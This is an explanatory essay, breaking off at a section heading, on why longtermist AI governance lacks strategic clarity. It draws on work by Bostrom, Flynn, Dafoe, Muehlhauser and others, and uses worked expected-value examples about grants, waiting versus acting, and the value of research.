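# Strategic clarity in longtermist AI governance: why the field struggles to choose between interventions

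## What strategic clarity means and why the field needs it

Longtermist AI governance is work on the rules, institutions and politics of artificial intelligence done mainly to benefit the long-term future, including by preventing human extinction. Since at least 2017, people in this field have said that they do not know which policies and projects to pursue. They lack what they call strategic clarity, a grounded account, detailed enough to act on, of the problem, the options and how those options lead to good outcomes.

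A funder with $1 million to give might have to choose between a campaign for stricter AI rules, a fellowship for future government officials, and research on which rules would help.

To back the campaign, the funder has to believe that the money would make a law more likely to pass, that companies would obey the law, and that the law would make the world safer. The last of these is the hardest to establish. Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of the field. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards, and he had no firm answer.

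The fellowship looks safer, because capable officials seem useful under almost any plan. But it helps only if the fellows reach posts that matter before crunch time, the field's term for the period when people make the decisions that most affect how advanced AI turns out. Nobody knows when that will be. The fellows would also need some idea of what to do once in office, so the fellowship mostly postpones the question that the campaign raises. Research addresses that question directly, but it is worth funding only if an answer could arrive in time, convince people and change where later money goes.

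The example is simplified, but its options are close to the real ones. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was funding research, advocacy for the few goals it had come to favour, efforts to build up the field's workforce, and training and advice for governments and companies.

### The basic terms

In a later edit to his post *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends.

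AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect the social outcomes of AI. It includes a company's internal rule about when to delay a release as well as statutes. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. Muehlhauser points out that even narrow, limited systems would qualify if the US and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and this led to a large accidental war.

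Other writers use the same words differently. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. One of its definitions of transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, while another requires only a practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. Two survey respondents who hold these definitions could agree on every fact about AI and still give different dates for the arrival of transformative AI.

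*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) uses "longtermist AI governance" to mean research, practice, advocacy and talent-building motivated by longtermism. The post also reports that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, did not share that outlook and might never have heard of it. The field's strategic problem therefore includes deciding which outsiders' work to fund.

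### From final aim to intervention

Practitioners reason along a chain with four levels: a final aim, a theory of victory, an intermediate goal and an intervention. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), a post for the think tank Rethink Priorities about a survey from late 2022, defines the two middle levels. A theory of victory is the main high-level plan for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and reach long-lasting good outcomes. An intermediate goal is more specific than a goal like "reduce existential risk from AI" but less specific than an intervention, which is a single action such as a grant, a bill or a research project.

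Suppose the final aim is to reduce existential risk from AI. In one theory of victory, the leading AI states agree to hold back the most dangerous systems until developers can show that they control them, and each state is able to check whether the others comply. This plan requires, among other things, that governments know who is running very large amounts of AI computing, so gaining that knowledge is an intermediate goal. One intervention that serves this goal would be a $1 million grant to engineers who build and test a device that reports how a data centre uses its chips.

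Each link in this chain is a claim that could be false. The engineers might fail, or states might refuse to install the device. Governments might get the information and never reach the bargain. The bargain might hold for ten years and then collapse at the worst moment, or it might leave the technology in the hands of a few governments that abuse it. Achieving the goal could also serve a rival plan, since a government that can see every large data centre can use that information to enforce a treaty or to race harder. The field uses the term "sign uncertainty" for this last kind of doubt, about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad overall.

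MichaelA and MaxRa gave their respondents two examples of intermediate goals from global health: developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and improving literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa. The vaccine example shows well how specific an intermediate goal should be, since it is narrower than "save lives" and broader than a grant to a named laboratory. But it makes the AI case look easier than it is. A trial can measure how many cases of malaria a vaccine prevents, and hardly anyone doubts that fewer cases would be good. No such trial can test whether achieving an intermediate goal in AI governance leads to a good outcome, because the transition to transformative AI happens once.

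The chain also rests on assumptions that its four levels leave out. Maas therefore proposes a wider unit, the "strategic approach", which combines a theory of victory and its intermediate goals with beliefs about technology and politics, and the historical analogies used to think about both. For example, the chip-reporting goal relies on the assumption that dangerous systems will continue to need large data centres. If small clusters turn out to be enough, the goal loses most of its value, even if views on the treaty haven't changed.

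### Clarity, consensus and coherence

Matthijs Maas's 2022 series of posts, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, maps fifteen competing views of the problem and distinguishes three strategic qualities a field can lack. Strategic clarity means having a sensible, detailed account that yields a plan of action. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone in the field shares the same account. Strategic coherence, the least demanding of the three, means that different groups' interventions do not seriously undermine one another.

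Organisations can each have strategic clarity without the field having consensus or coherence. For example, one organisation might have a worked-out case that a single, well-guarded public project should build the most powerful AI systems, and lobby governments to move talent and chips into that project. Another might have an equally worked-out case that concentrated power is the main danger, and lobby against any such project. Both have clarity because they know exactly what to do next, but they lack consensus because they disagree, and coherence because one can succeed only if the other fails. At most one of them can be right about the project, so a clear account can still be mistaken. If the second organisation worked on rules for reporting AI accidents instead, the field would regain coherence without the two agreeing on anything more. A field can also have consensus without clarity if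 everyone agrees that talented people should go into government but nobody can say what those people should push for.

Maas doubts that the field needs consensus. Several perspectives, each clear on its own terms, might serve it better than one shared view, as long as the groups that hold them don't interfere with each other. But the field does need at least one perspective clear enough to act on.

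Muehlhauser takes a similar view from the funder's side. In a footnote to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he explains that Open Philanthropy could commit large sums to a goal without expert consensus if it had enough clarity of its own. He adds that clarity and consensus probably go together, and that disagreement in this field reflects a real lack of clarity about fundamental questions. This is plausible, but the inference is loose, because people also disagree when they value different things, and someone may have a sound account that has failed to persuade the rest. The difference between consensus and clarity matters when interpreting surveys, which can measure how far respondents agree but not whether any of them is right.

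### What a bottleneck claim asserts

MichaelA and MaxRa call limited strategic clarity "a key bottleneck" for the field. Taken strictly, this means that improving strategic clarity would help the field progress more than relieving any other constraint, which is a stronger claim than saying that clarity is scarce.

Suppose a field can choose 10 projects on good grounds, has enough people to run 25, and has enough money to fund 40. It completes 10 good projects, and doubling the money doesn't change that. Doubling the number of well-chosen projects doubles the output, but tripling it raises the output only to 25, because the field doesn't have enough people to run more. The claim that strategic clarity is the main constraint therefore depends on the other constraints and is true only for a time.

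Real constraints are less rigid, and development economists have a more general version. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked which reforms a poor country should try first when it cannot do everything. They describe an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or market failures, each of which drives a wedge between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. If $\tau_j$ is the size of distortion $j$ and $u$ is the welfare of the average person, then

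$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial\,[\mu_i^s - \mu_i^p]}{\partial \tau_j}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion $j$ slightly, and $\mu_i^s$ and $\mu_i^p$ are the values that society and private agents, respectively, put on a little more of activity $i$. The sum measures the indirect effects on every other distorted activity. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest $\lambda$.

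Knock-on effects can make a reform do more harm than good. In one of the paper's examples, a country has tariffs on both a finished good and a part that goes into it. Cutting only the tariff on the part makes the over-protected finished good even more profitable to produce, and the country may end up poorer. Because such interactions are very hard to predict, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to choose changes whose direct gain is large enough that side effects are unlikely to cancel it. Similarly, in AI governance, funding that arrives before people in the field can tell good goals from bad ones speeds up work on both.

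### Evidence for and against such a claim

*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists four signs that a constraint is binding, taken from later work by Hausmann and two other colleagues. These signs also apply fairly well to strategic clarity, though each has another possible explanation.

- The constraint has a high shadow price, meaning that a little more of the scarce thing would be worth a lot. Funders with unspent money who would pay heavily for sound advice on goals fit this sign. Unspent money alone does not, since a shortage of people to fund produces it too.
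- When the constraint moves, so does the result. If a goal's value became clear and money and policy soon followed, the claim gains support. It loses support if everyone already accepted a measure and still nothing happened.
- People try to get around the constraint, as firms buy generators where the power grid fails. In AI governance they would choose work that pays off under many strategies, such as training and building credibility. Some would choose it anyway.
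- Those who need the scarce thing least do best. Groups with one fixed demand would then outgrow groups whose work depends on weighing many goals, although donors may simply like a simple message.

The second sign is probably the most informative, because it distinguishes the case for strategic clarity from its main rival, the case for advocacy. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of a think tank, argues that good measures already exist and that additional effort now does more through advocacy than through research. Both sides make claims about where additional effort would do more, so evidence can in principle favour one over the other.

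When organisations are asked what holds them back, a lack of complaints about strategy is only weak evidence that their strategy is good, because organisations with a bad strategy often don't know it is bad. *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization* (Wildeford, 2024) lists skill at strategy and prioritisation as a constraint, alongside talent, management, operations capacity, funding and others. In the comments, Wildeford guesses that most organisations would report a lack of funding, talent or management.

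Counting output can also mislead. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe how average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without, on average, raising incomes. Ghana's schooling grew to nearly Mexico's level while its income per person stagnated. In some countries the schools taught very little. In others, the skills may have existed but other obstacles kept employers from using them. If a decade of strategy papers achieved little, there would be two similar explanations. The papers may have produced no clarity, which would leave clarity as the bottleneck, or they may have produced some that nobody acted on, which would put the bottleneck elsewhere.

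Even if a bottleneck claim is true, it does not settle how to spend the $1 million. Lippolis reports the objection that a reformer could ease two constraints by half instead of removing one, and notes that the inventors of the method often recommend working on several at once. The method also identifies the constraint that binds today but gives little help in predicting the next one. This matters because some constraints take longer to relieve than others. A study may take a year, while a fellow may need ten to reach a senior post. A funder convinced that clarity is the bottleneck could still reasonably choose the fellowship if it expected the answers to come before there were officials able to use them.

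## 2014 to 2019: the advice to untangle the questions before acting

The fear that a well-meant project could do harm predates the field's discussion of bottlenecks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, described it in general terms in a talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

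### Considerations that reverse a conclusion

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if taking it into account would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. He gives the example of a hiker who has been fine-tuning a route through a forest and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may now point anywhere, so the hiker can no longer trust the earlier corrections. For utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more precisely as one that radically changes the expected value of achieving some high-level subgoal.

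Several of these can support opposite conclusions about the same subgoal, and Bostrom calls such a series a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to increase funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Some of its steps come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
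2. Don't fund it. Armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and the risks grow if responsible people leave it to irresponsible ones.
4. Don't fund it. The responsible people are already ahead, so more money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare.
5. Fund it. Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base, takes longer, and so leaves more time for preparation.
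6. Oppose funding. Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, whereas nanotechnology would do little about the danger from superintelligence.
7. Don't oppose funding. A small group can hardly slow the technology, and its opposition would alienate the scientists whose help it needs with safeguards.

The recommendation has flipped six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the seventh step is the last. Someone who stopped at the fifth step would have lobbied for a crash programme, which they would have opposed had they gone one step further. The fourth and fifth steps are easier to test than some of the others because they rest on factual claims about who is ahead and when people begin to prepare. Part of the confusion comes from reasoning through all the steps without checking such claims.

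Bostrom suggests several reasons why people who care about the very long term meet so many of these reversals. Billions of people have tried to lead a good life and learned from the results, but nobody has experience of the far future. We may also be close enough to a turning point in history to see its rough shape, but too far away to know what to do about it. Even a trivial act can then look doubtful. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a handy mailing list might slightly speed up AI and so make the world worse in expectation.

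Bostrom's partial remedy is to look for "signposts", quantities that people can recognise from a distance and have good reason to want more or less of. It is hard to meet both requirements at once. More expected value is good by definition, but knowing this doesn't help a funder choose between projects. It is easy to count the people in a room and hard to say whether a fuller room is better. Intermediate goals in AI governance face the same trade-off. Bostrom's own tentative list included slower progress in computer hardware, a lead of many years for whichever team develops advanced AI first, and faster work on controlling such systems. He could not tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

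He had no crisp advice for people in this position. He suggested avoiding hasty steps, especially irrevocable ones, paying for more analysis, and building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. He also recommended reacting less to each new argument than seems warranted, since another may soon follow.

### Flynn's case for waiting

Three years later, Carrick Flynn gave similarly cautious career advice. He had handled recruitment at FHI for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), he argued that the field could not yet use most of the people who wanted to join it.

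His argument starts from the premise that a good strategy for advanced AI depends on enormous, poorly defined and entangled problems, such as how arms races develop, how open research should be, and whether one dominant AI project would be safer than several. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the example of what AI development could look like. It might be gradual, like the spread of industrial machinery, or come as a sudden jump. With a good classification of scenarios, researchers could say that a policy helps in two of them and fails in a third. But terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were so vague that even well-known thinkers with rival pictures of the future struggled to explain to one another what they meant.

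Flynn called the work of sorting out such problems "disentanglement research", a term he admitted was "squishy" and made up for the occasion. He thought very few people could do it, and his model was Bostrom. Flynn had tried and failed himself, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He considered it a separate aptitude that is easy to recognise in finished work but very hard to predict, and thought the only good sign of it was having done such work before.

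On this account, the rest of the field depends on those few people, and most concrete policy work has to wait until they have turned a tangle into clear questions. Ordinary specialists can then study those questions, and their answers give a strategic direction. That direction leads to policy recommendations, which dozens or hundreds of others can carry out.

Flynn therefore advised most newcomers to build up their skills and move into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly when the direction became clear. He thought the time for action might be very short. He made exceptions for experts in a few subjects, such as Chinese politics and international relations, and for managers and administrators, whose scarcity he considered a second, smaller bottleneck.

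He listed policy questions that the field could not answer. Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI lab, or more government money for AI research? How should governments regulate lethal autonomous weapons? Should there be strict liability for AI accidents, so that whoever is responsible pays for the damage even if they were not careless?

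Flynn did not want to do what an ordinary lobbyist would, which is to pick the likelier answer and change course later if it proved wrong. His reason was path dependence, meaning that early choices tend to narrow later ones. It is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. He also did not trust familiar rules of thumb. He had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good, although nobody held these views firmly.

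He did think a few recommendations were safe: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, another reader of the draft, replied that a big new project might leak information or politicise the issue, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that open themselves to inspection. Nobody knew which approach was better, so the advice to avoid arms races was robust only as a general aim.

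Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions remained unanswered and how useful the answers would be. If many clear, useful questions remained in 2017, ordinary researchers could have worked on them, and the shortage of people with the rare aptitude Flynn described would have held back much less of the field.

The post now opens with the words "No longer endorsed". Flynn gives no reason there, and a reader who asked for an updated assessment about three years later received no reply in the thread. He may have changed his mind about the bottleneck, thought that it had eased, or decided that recruitment advice from 2017 was out of date, so the label is poor evidence against any particular step of the argument. The term he coined in the post is still used as a tag on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, where the tag page *Disentanglement research* also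 lists a post from Maas's 2022 series.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter, with experience in medicine, doubted that clever outsiders could untangle these questions by thinking about them. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and people learn to understand such organisations by dealing with them. The commenter wrote that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a complete set of hypotheses about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience there could refute them in minutes. The criticism was apt, because Flynn's endnotes gave such a set of hypotheses as an example of what disentanglement research might produce.

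This objection is much stronger for some of Flynn's questions than for others. Whether strict liability would make AI companies more careful depends on courts, insurers and legal departments, and people who have worked with them know things that no one could deduce. But no one has experienced the arrival of transformative AI, so experience helps less with the question of whether one dominant project would be safer than several. The commenter and Flynn gave nearly the same career advice, which was to work inside the institutions that matter. But Flynn thought people there would mostly be preparing to carry out a strategy, while the commenter thought the strategy had to draw heavily on their experience.

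Another commenter asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear, since it may be impossible to foresee every pitfall of a policy. They suggested that it might be better to start, watch what happens and correct mistakes. They also thought that some opportunities to influence policy would last only one to five years.

A third, who had inside knowledge of Washington, used Flynn's point about path dependence to argue for engaging early. On this view, people who speak up early gain a reputation and shape how officials think about the subject, while those who hold back leave that chance to others who care less about getting it right. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. If careful people stayed out, governments would still make AI policy, but with less thought. Early mistakes could even be useful if they were reversible, because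 the same mistakes would do more harm later.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these objections weaken the case for waiting. Suppose a proposed law has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and nobody can repeal it. Passing it now does $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ units of good on average. If research is certain to reveal whether the law is good, and its supporters are certain to still have the chance to pass it, then Flynn's advice to wait is much better. It does $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ units of good on average, because the supporters will pass the law only if it is good.

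Now let $r$ be the chance that the research settles the matter in time and $s$ the chance that the opportunity survives. If the opportunity survives but the research has failed, supporters pass the law anyway, for an average gain of 2. Waiting is then worth

$$s\,[\,6r + 2(1-r)\,] = s\,(2 + 4r)$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$ this comes to 1.6, so acting at once is slightly better. But if the opportunity is certain to survive, waiting is never worse than acting, however poor the research. Doubt about whether the bottleneck will clear is therefore not enough to refute Flynn's advice. There must also be a risk that the opportunity will disappear, or some other harm from delay that this calculation leaves out, such as a rival's worse law filling the gap.

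Path dependence matters just as much. If legislators could repeal a harmful law after it had done only 1 unit of damage, passing it now would be worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 1 = 5.6$, almost as good as waiting for perfect research. Flynn's advice therefore works best for measures that are hard to undo and can safely wait, which may be true of a national AI lab, and worst for something like a reporting rule with an expiry date. If he made a mistake, it was applying this advice to nearly all of AI policy.

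The research was slow. In 2021, four years after Flynn told people to prepare for when the direction became clear, Muehlhauser was still describing a lack of clarity about fundamental questions.

### Dafoe's list of questions

Flynn had told readers to expect a broad research agenda from FHI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI there, released it in August 2018 as *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). It sorts the field's questions into three clusters and explains them by comparing them to building a new city.

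| Cluster | In the city | A sample question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will new abilities arrive one by one or nearly all at once? |
| AI politics | What developers, residents and businesses want, and how they might clash | When would a state take control of AI research or close it off? |
| AI ideal governance | Master plans for the best city | What would countries build together if they could cooperate? |

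The first topic in the agenda gives a fair idea of what disentangling looks like when somebody does it. "Will progress be sudden?" is too vague to study, so Dafoe breaks it into mechanisms. One of them is that progress may need several inputs, such as computing power, data and algorithms, and the scarcest input sets the pace. A footnote expresses this as

$$f(X, Y, Z) = \min(X, Y, Z)$$

If $Y$ and $Z$ are already at 1 and $X$ is at 0, total progress is 0. If $X$ then rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck, and an input that is plentiful before the others are ready is an "overhang". Researchers can now replace part of the vague question with something they can try to estimate, which is how much existing computing power people could switch to a new algorithm if someone discovered it.

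Dafoe put this topic first because so much depends on it. If most of the important abilities arrive together, much of the agenda's proposed work on the kinds of AI and the order in which they arrive would be unproductive. Whether they do is therefore what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, in this case for the research agenda itself.

The scheme did not consistently include the step from understanding to recommendation. An earlier draft, which Flynn quotes, had a fourth cluster called policy, for crafting the measures that governments would adopt. The 2018 agenda mentions policy but does not list it as a cluster. Dafoe (2019) restored it in a set of slides as the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The omission may have been a matter of presentation, but Flynn's would-be policy workers were waiting for exactly this translation.

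The agenda also doesn't rank its questions. Dafoe warns readers not to expect strong advice about priorities. He says this was deliberate, because he thought a vast range of work needed doing and people should specialise in what suited them. He writes that a question is more likely to be important if it could reveal or address a crucial consideration or directly inform an urgent policy decision, but his simplest rule of thumb is to begin with whatever grabs you most. This is reasonable guidance for a community of researchers, who can work on different questions and see what turns up, but it would be little help to a funder with $1 million and three proposals.

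Dafoe gave less support to waiting than Flynn did. He noted that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance. He also wanted the principles and institutional mechanisms that would matter in the long term to be embedded early, while the stakes were still fairly low. Path dependence is the reason for haste. If early arrangements tend to last, it is worth getting good ones in place before powerful actors have much to lose, though Flynn worried that nobody yet knew which ones were good.

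### When to stop doing strategy research

Flynn's advice didn't make clear how anyone would know when the questions were untangled enough. In June 2019, *A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) offered a partial answer. It argues that the field should give strategy research a higher priority than other kinds of research. The three wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a new organisation devoted to strategy for reducing existential risk, and they say it helps to explain why the organisation exists, so they were making the case for their own line of work.

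They distinguish three levels of research, which lead to a fourth level, implementation. Values research is about what is worth achieving. Strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, for example how to divide resources between AI and other existential risks. Tactics research covers narrower questions about one part of the resulting plan. If that part is reducing competition over human-level AI, one such question is how to build trust between the US and Chinese governments. People who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, but one they haven't examined. For instance, they may assume that if something seems important, they should try to persuade influential people of it.

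They propose that the value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve over time. Progress is slow at first, during the phase that includes disentanglement, because the level above is still unclear and the problems are messy. It then speeds up as each good result raises several new questions. Finally it slows again, when the remaining questions are too hard or need information that nobody has, and the next dollar does more good one level down. Their rule is to do research at the highest level that is still the most sensitive to new information. In 2019 they thought that level was strategy.

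This improves on Flynn's account in one respect. Flynn had most of the field waiting for one kind of work to finish, whereas Rozendal and colleagues would put some effort into tactics and even implementation from the start, partly because trying things out can reduce strategic uncertainty. But the curve is hard to use as a guide because progress is slow at both ends. A field that has produced few strategic insights for several years could be at the beginning, where it should persist, or near the end, where it should move on, and there is no sure way to tell which from the model.

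Rozendal and colleagues named three circumstances in which more strategy research would be the wrong choice. Dangerous AI might arrive too soon for the research to pay off. There might already be enough knowledge to act on but too few people willing and able to use it, in which case lobbying would do more good, an argument that advocates repeated more forcefully in the 2020s. Or other people might be about to do something hard to reverse, and careful actors would have to step in to limit the damage. They thought that some hard-to-reverse actions were already under way but that only some groups could do much about them. They left it to later work to judge how much all three considerations matter, although the case for waiting depends heavily on them.

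They also acknowledged that strategy research can do harm. It may uncover dangerous ideas or waste talented people's time. It may also exaggerate uncertainty, so that careful people hold back and careless ones take the lead. The commenter from Washington had feared something similar in 2017.

A commenter named Max disagreed most sharply. He thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that this type of research had already found nearly all the ones it could reliably find. He expected progress to look more like executives debating their company's strategy in a meeting than Newton working out the laws of mechanics. Kristoffersson was more optimistic. Max said Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do it sooner, but added that foundational research might need time.

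## 2020 to 2021: a funder explains why it cannot tell which goals help

While researchers debated how long to go on untangling questions, Open Philanthropy had to decide how to give away its money. Its head of AI governance grantmaking explained the difficulty to a general audience in 2020 and, more bluntly, to effective altruists in July 2021.

Muehlhauser opened the 2020 post with a success from another field. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in its stockpile, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that some of them would go astray. Its researchers briefed two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that building a consensus among their colleagues took only three to four weeks. The Nunn-Lugar Act followed, and by 2013 it had helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

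Muehlhauser warned against treating this as a model for AI. One important difference is that even people who doubted the programme would work could hardly doubt that having fewer unguarded warheads would be good. In AI governance, he had few goals that were so clearly good. Faster AI development, for instance, might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare for transformative AI. He didn't know which effect would be larger, so he couldn't tell whether speeding up AI development would help or harm.

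### What possible harm does to a grant's value

In a footnote he put numbers on the problem by comparing two imaginary grants of $1 million each.

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of harm | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail or help | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that might also do harm | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

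The harmless grant is worth $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 100 = 40$ units. The risky one is worth $0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-100) + 0.4 \times 100 = 20$. The risky grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much.

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. This approach works well when failed grants achieve nothing and lose only the money, but much less well when they do harm, because each harmful grant cancels out a success elsewhere.

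The lower value can be enough to rule a grant out. Open Philanthropy recommended only grants above some threshold of expected benefit per dollar, although it had not yet settled on one for its longtermist work. If the threshold were 30 units per $1 million, it would make the harmless grant and refuse the risky one, even though it expected the risky one to do good on balance. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty often led his team to set a goal aside. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in areas such as grants for technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

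He therefore had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because his expectations about their effects were still changing as he learned more. The post nevertheless lists 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that had at least something to do with AI governance, and by his rough estimate 22 of them went almost entirely to it. Some of the grants supported the few goals he had come to favour, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. He also named published work that he suspected had improved humanity's chances, though he presumed each improvement was very small and usually had some doubt about whether the work had helped or done harm.

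### What research on the sign is worth

If doubt about the sign is so expensive, a funder might simply pay for research to remove it. How much that research is worth depends heavily on how reliable it is, as an example shows. (The numbers are invented and are not Muehlhauser's.)

Suppose a $1 million grant would achieve a goal that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. The grant's expected value is 0, so the funder has no reason to make it. Now suppose researchers can study the goal first, and that their verdict on its sign is correct with probability $q$. The funder makes the grant only if the verdict is favourable, which happens half the time. When it is, the goal is good with probability $q$ and bad with probability $1-q$, so the study is worth

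$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,100q - 100(1-q)\,] = 50(2q - 1)$$

A study that is certain to be right is worth 50 units, one that is right 60% of the time is worth 10, and one that is right half the time is worth nothing, because the funder could do as well by tossing a coin. Weak strategy research therefore adds little to any single grant.

It can still pay for itself if many grants depend on the same answer. With fifty such grants, the 60% study would be worth 500 units. But this assumes the funder will make any grant with a positive expected value. With a threshold of 30 units, a favourable result from the 60% study isn't enough, because it raises the grant's expected value only to $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$. The funder would refuse the grant whatever the researchers found, so the study would be worth nothing, however many grants depended on it. To change the decision on its own, the study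 would have to be right more than 65% of the time.

Weak studies can together provide stronger evidence, at least in principle. Two favourable verdicts that are each 60% reliable raise the probability that the goal is good to $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or about 69%, which puts the grant's value at about 38 units, above the threshold. But that calculation assumes the two teams make their mistakes independently, which is probably false in a small field where people read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues.

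Muehlhauser's 2021 assessment of the research was roughly what one would expect if most of it was weak in this sense. He wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that several people, including him, had tried for years to provide strategic clarity, and that some recent work had added a little, but not enough to make it much clearer which goals were robustly good. Such research has to be probably correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, and he thought it very hard to achieve all three.

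He listed the work since 2015 that he had found most informative. The list included studies by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy itself of how soon advanced AI might arrive, and research on semiconductor supply chains by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It also included *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy in which machine minds have displaced human workers. Most of this work concerns what might happen or who controls an important input. A funder can learn from it when to expect transformative AI and which companies make the chips, but still not know whether slowing AI down would be good.

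### Three shortages that make one another worse

Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He named three bottlenecks.

- Very few people are sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still have the interests, skills and experience for AI governance. He guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, based on roughly 6,500 active effective altruists, of whom about 40% ranked the long-term future as their top cause. For comparison, an online forum for antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, had about 105,000 members.
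- The field lacked the strategic clarity and forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals were worth the money, or even whether achieving them would do more good than harm.
- It was hard to define research projects that would clarify those goals if the researchers did not themselves think about the questions as longtermists.

The difficulty of delegating research is the least obvious of these. In a minority of cases, the research might have uncovered dangerous information. More often, the problem was that people with different concerns approach the same question differently. For example, a funder might ask an expert on trade whether the US should restrict chip exports to China. The expert could produce an excellent study of the effects on trade, alliances and military strength over the next ten years. But if the funder wanted to know whether the restrictions would make the two governments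 more or less likely to cooperate on much more powerful AI systems in twenty years, the study might not help much, even if everything in it were correct.

In the Alignment Newsletter's *AN #157* (2021), Rohin Shah summarised the post and connected the bottlenecks by asking how a funder might get round each one. If there are too few longtermists, a funder could pay other people to work on the relevant problems, but it has to know which problems those are. It could pay people to find out, but few longtermists are available for that either, and others can't easily do it.

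The shortages probably also make one another worse in ways that this chain leaves out. As long as only longtermists can do the strategy research, it needs the same few people whom governments, companies and funders want for other jobs. Useful briefs for outside experts are harder to write while nobody knows which narrow questions matter most. Newcomers find few well-defined projects to join, so the field is slow to make much use of the people it attracts.

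Progress on one bottleneck should also ease the others. Muehlhauser pointed out that with clearer goals, Open Philanthropy could fund anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever they thought about the long-term future. This would relieve the shortage of people even if the number of longtermists stayed the same. Recruiting many more longtermists would help less, because they would still have to work out what to do. Clarity therefore looks like the most valuable of the three to obtain, though not the easiest, since funders know much more about training people than about settling whether faster AI is good.

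He did not rank the bottlenecks himself. The main symptom he described, having money he could not spend well, could result from a shortage of people or a shortage of clear goals.

### What hundreds of hours of discussion can show

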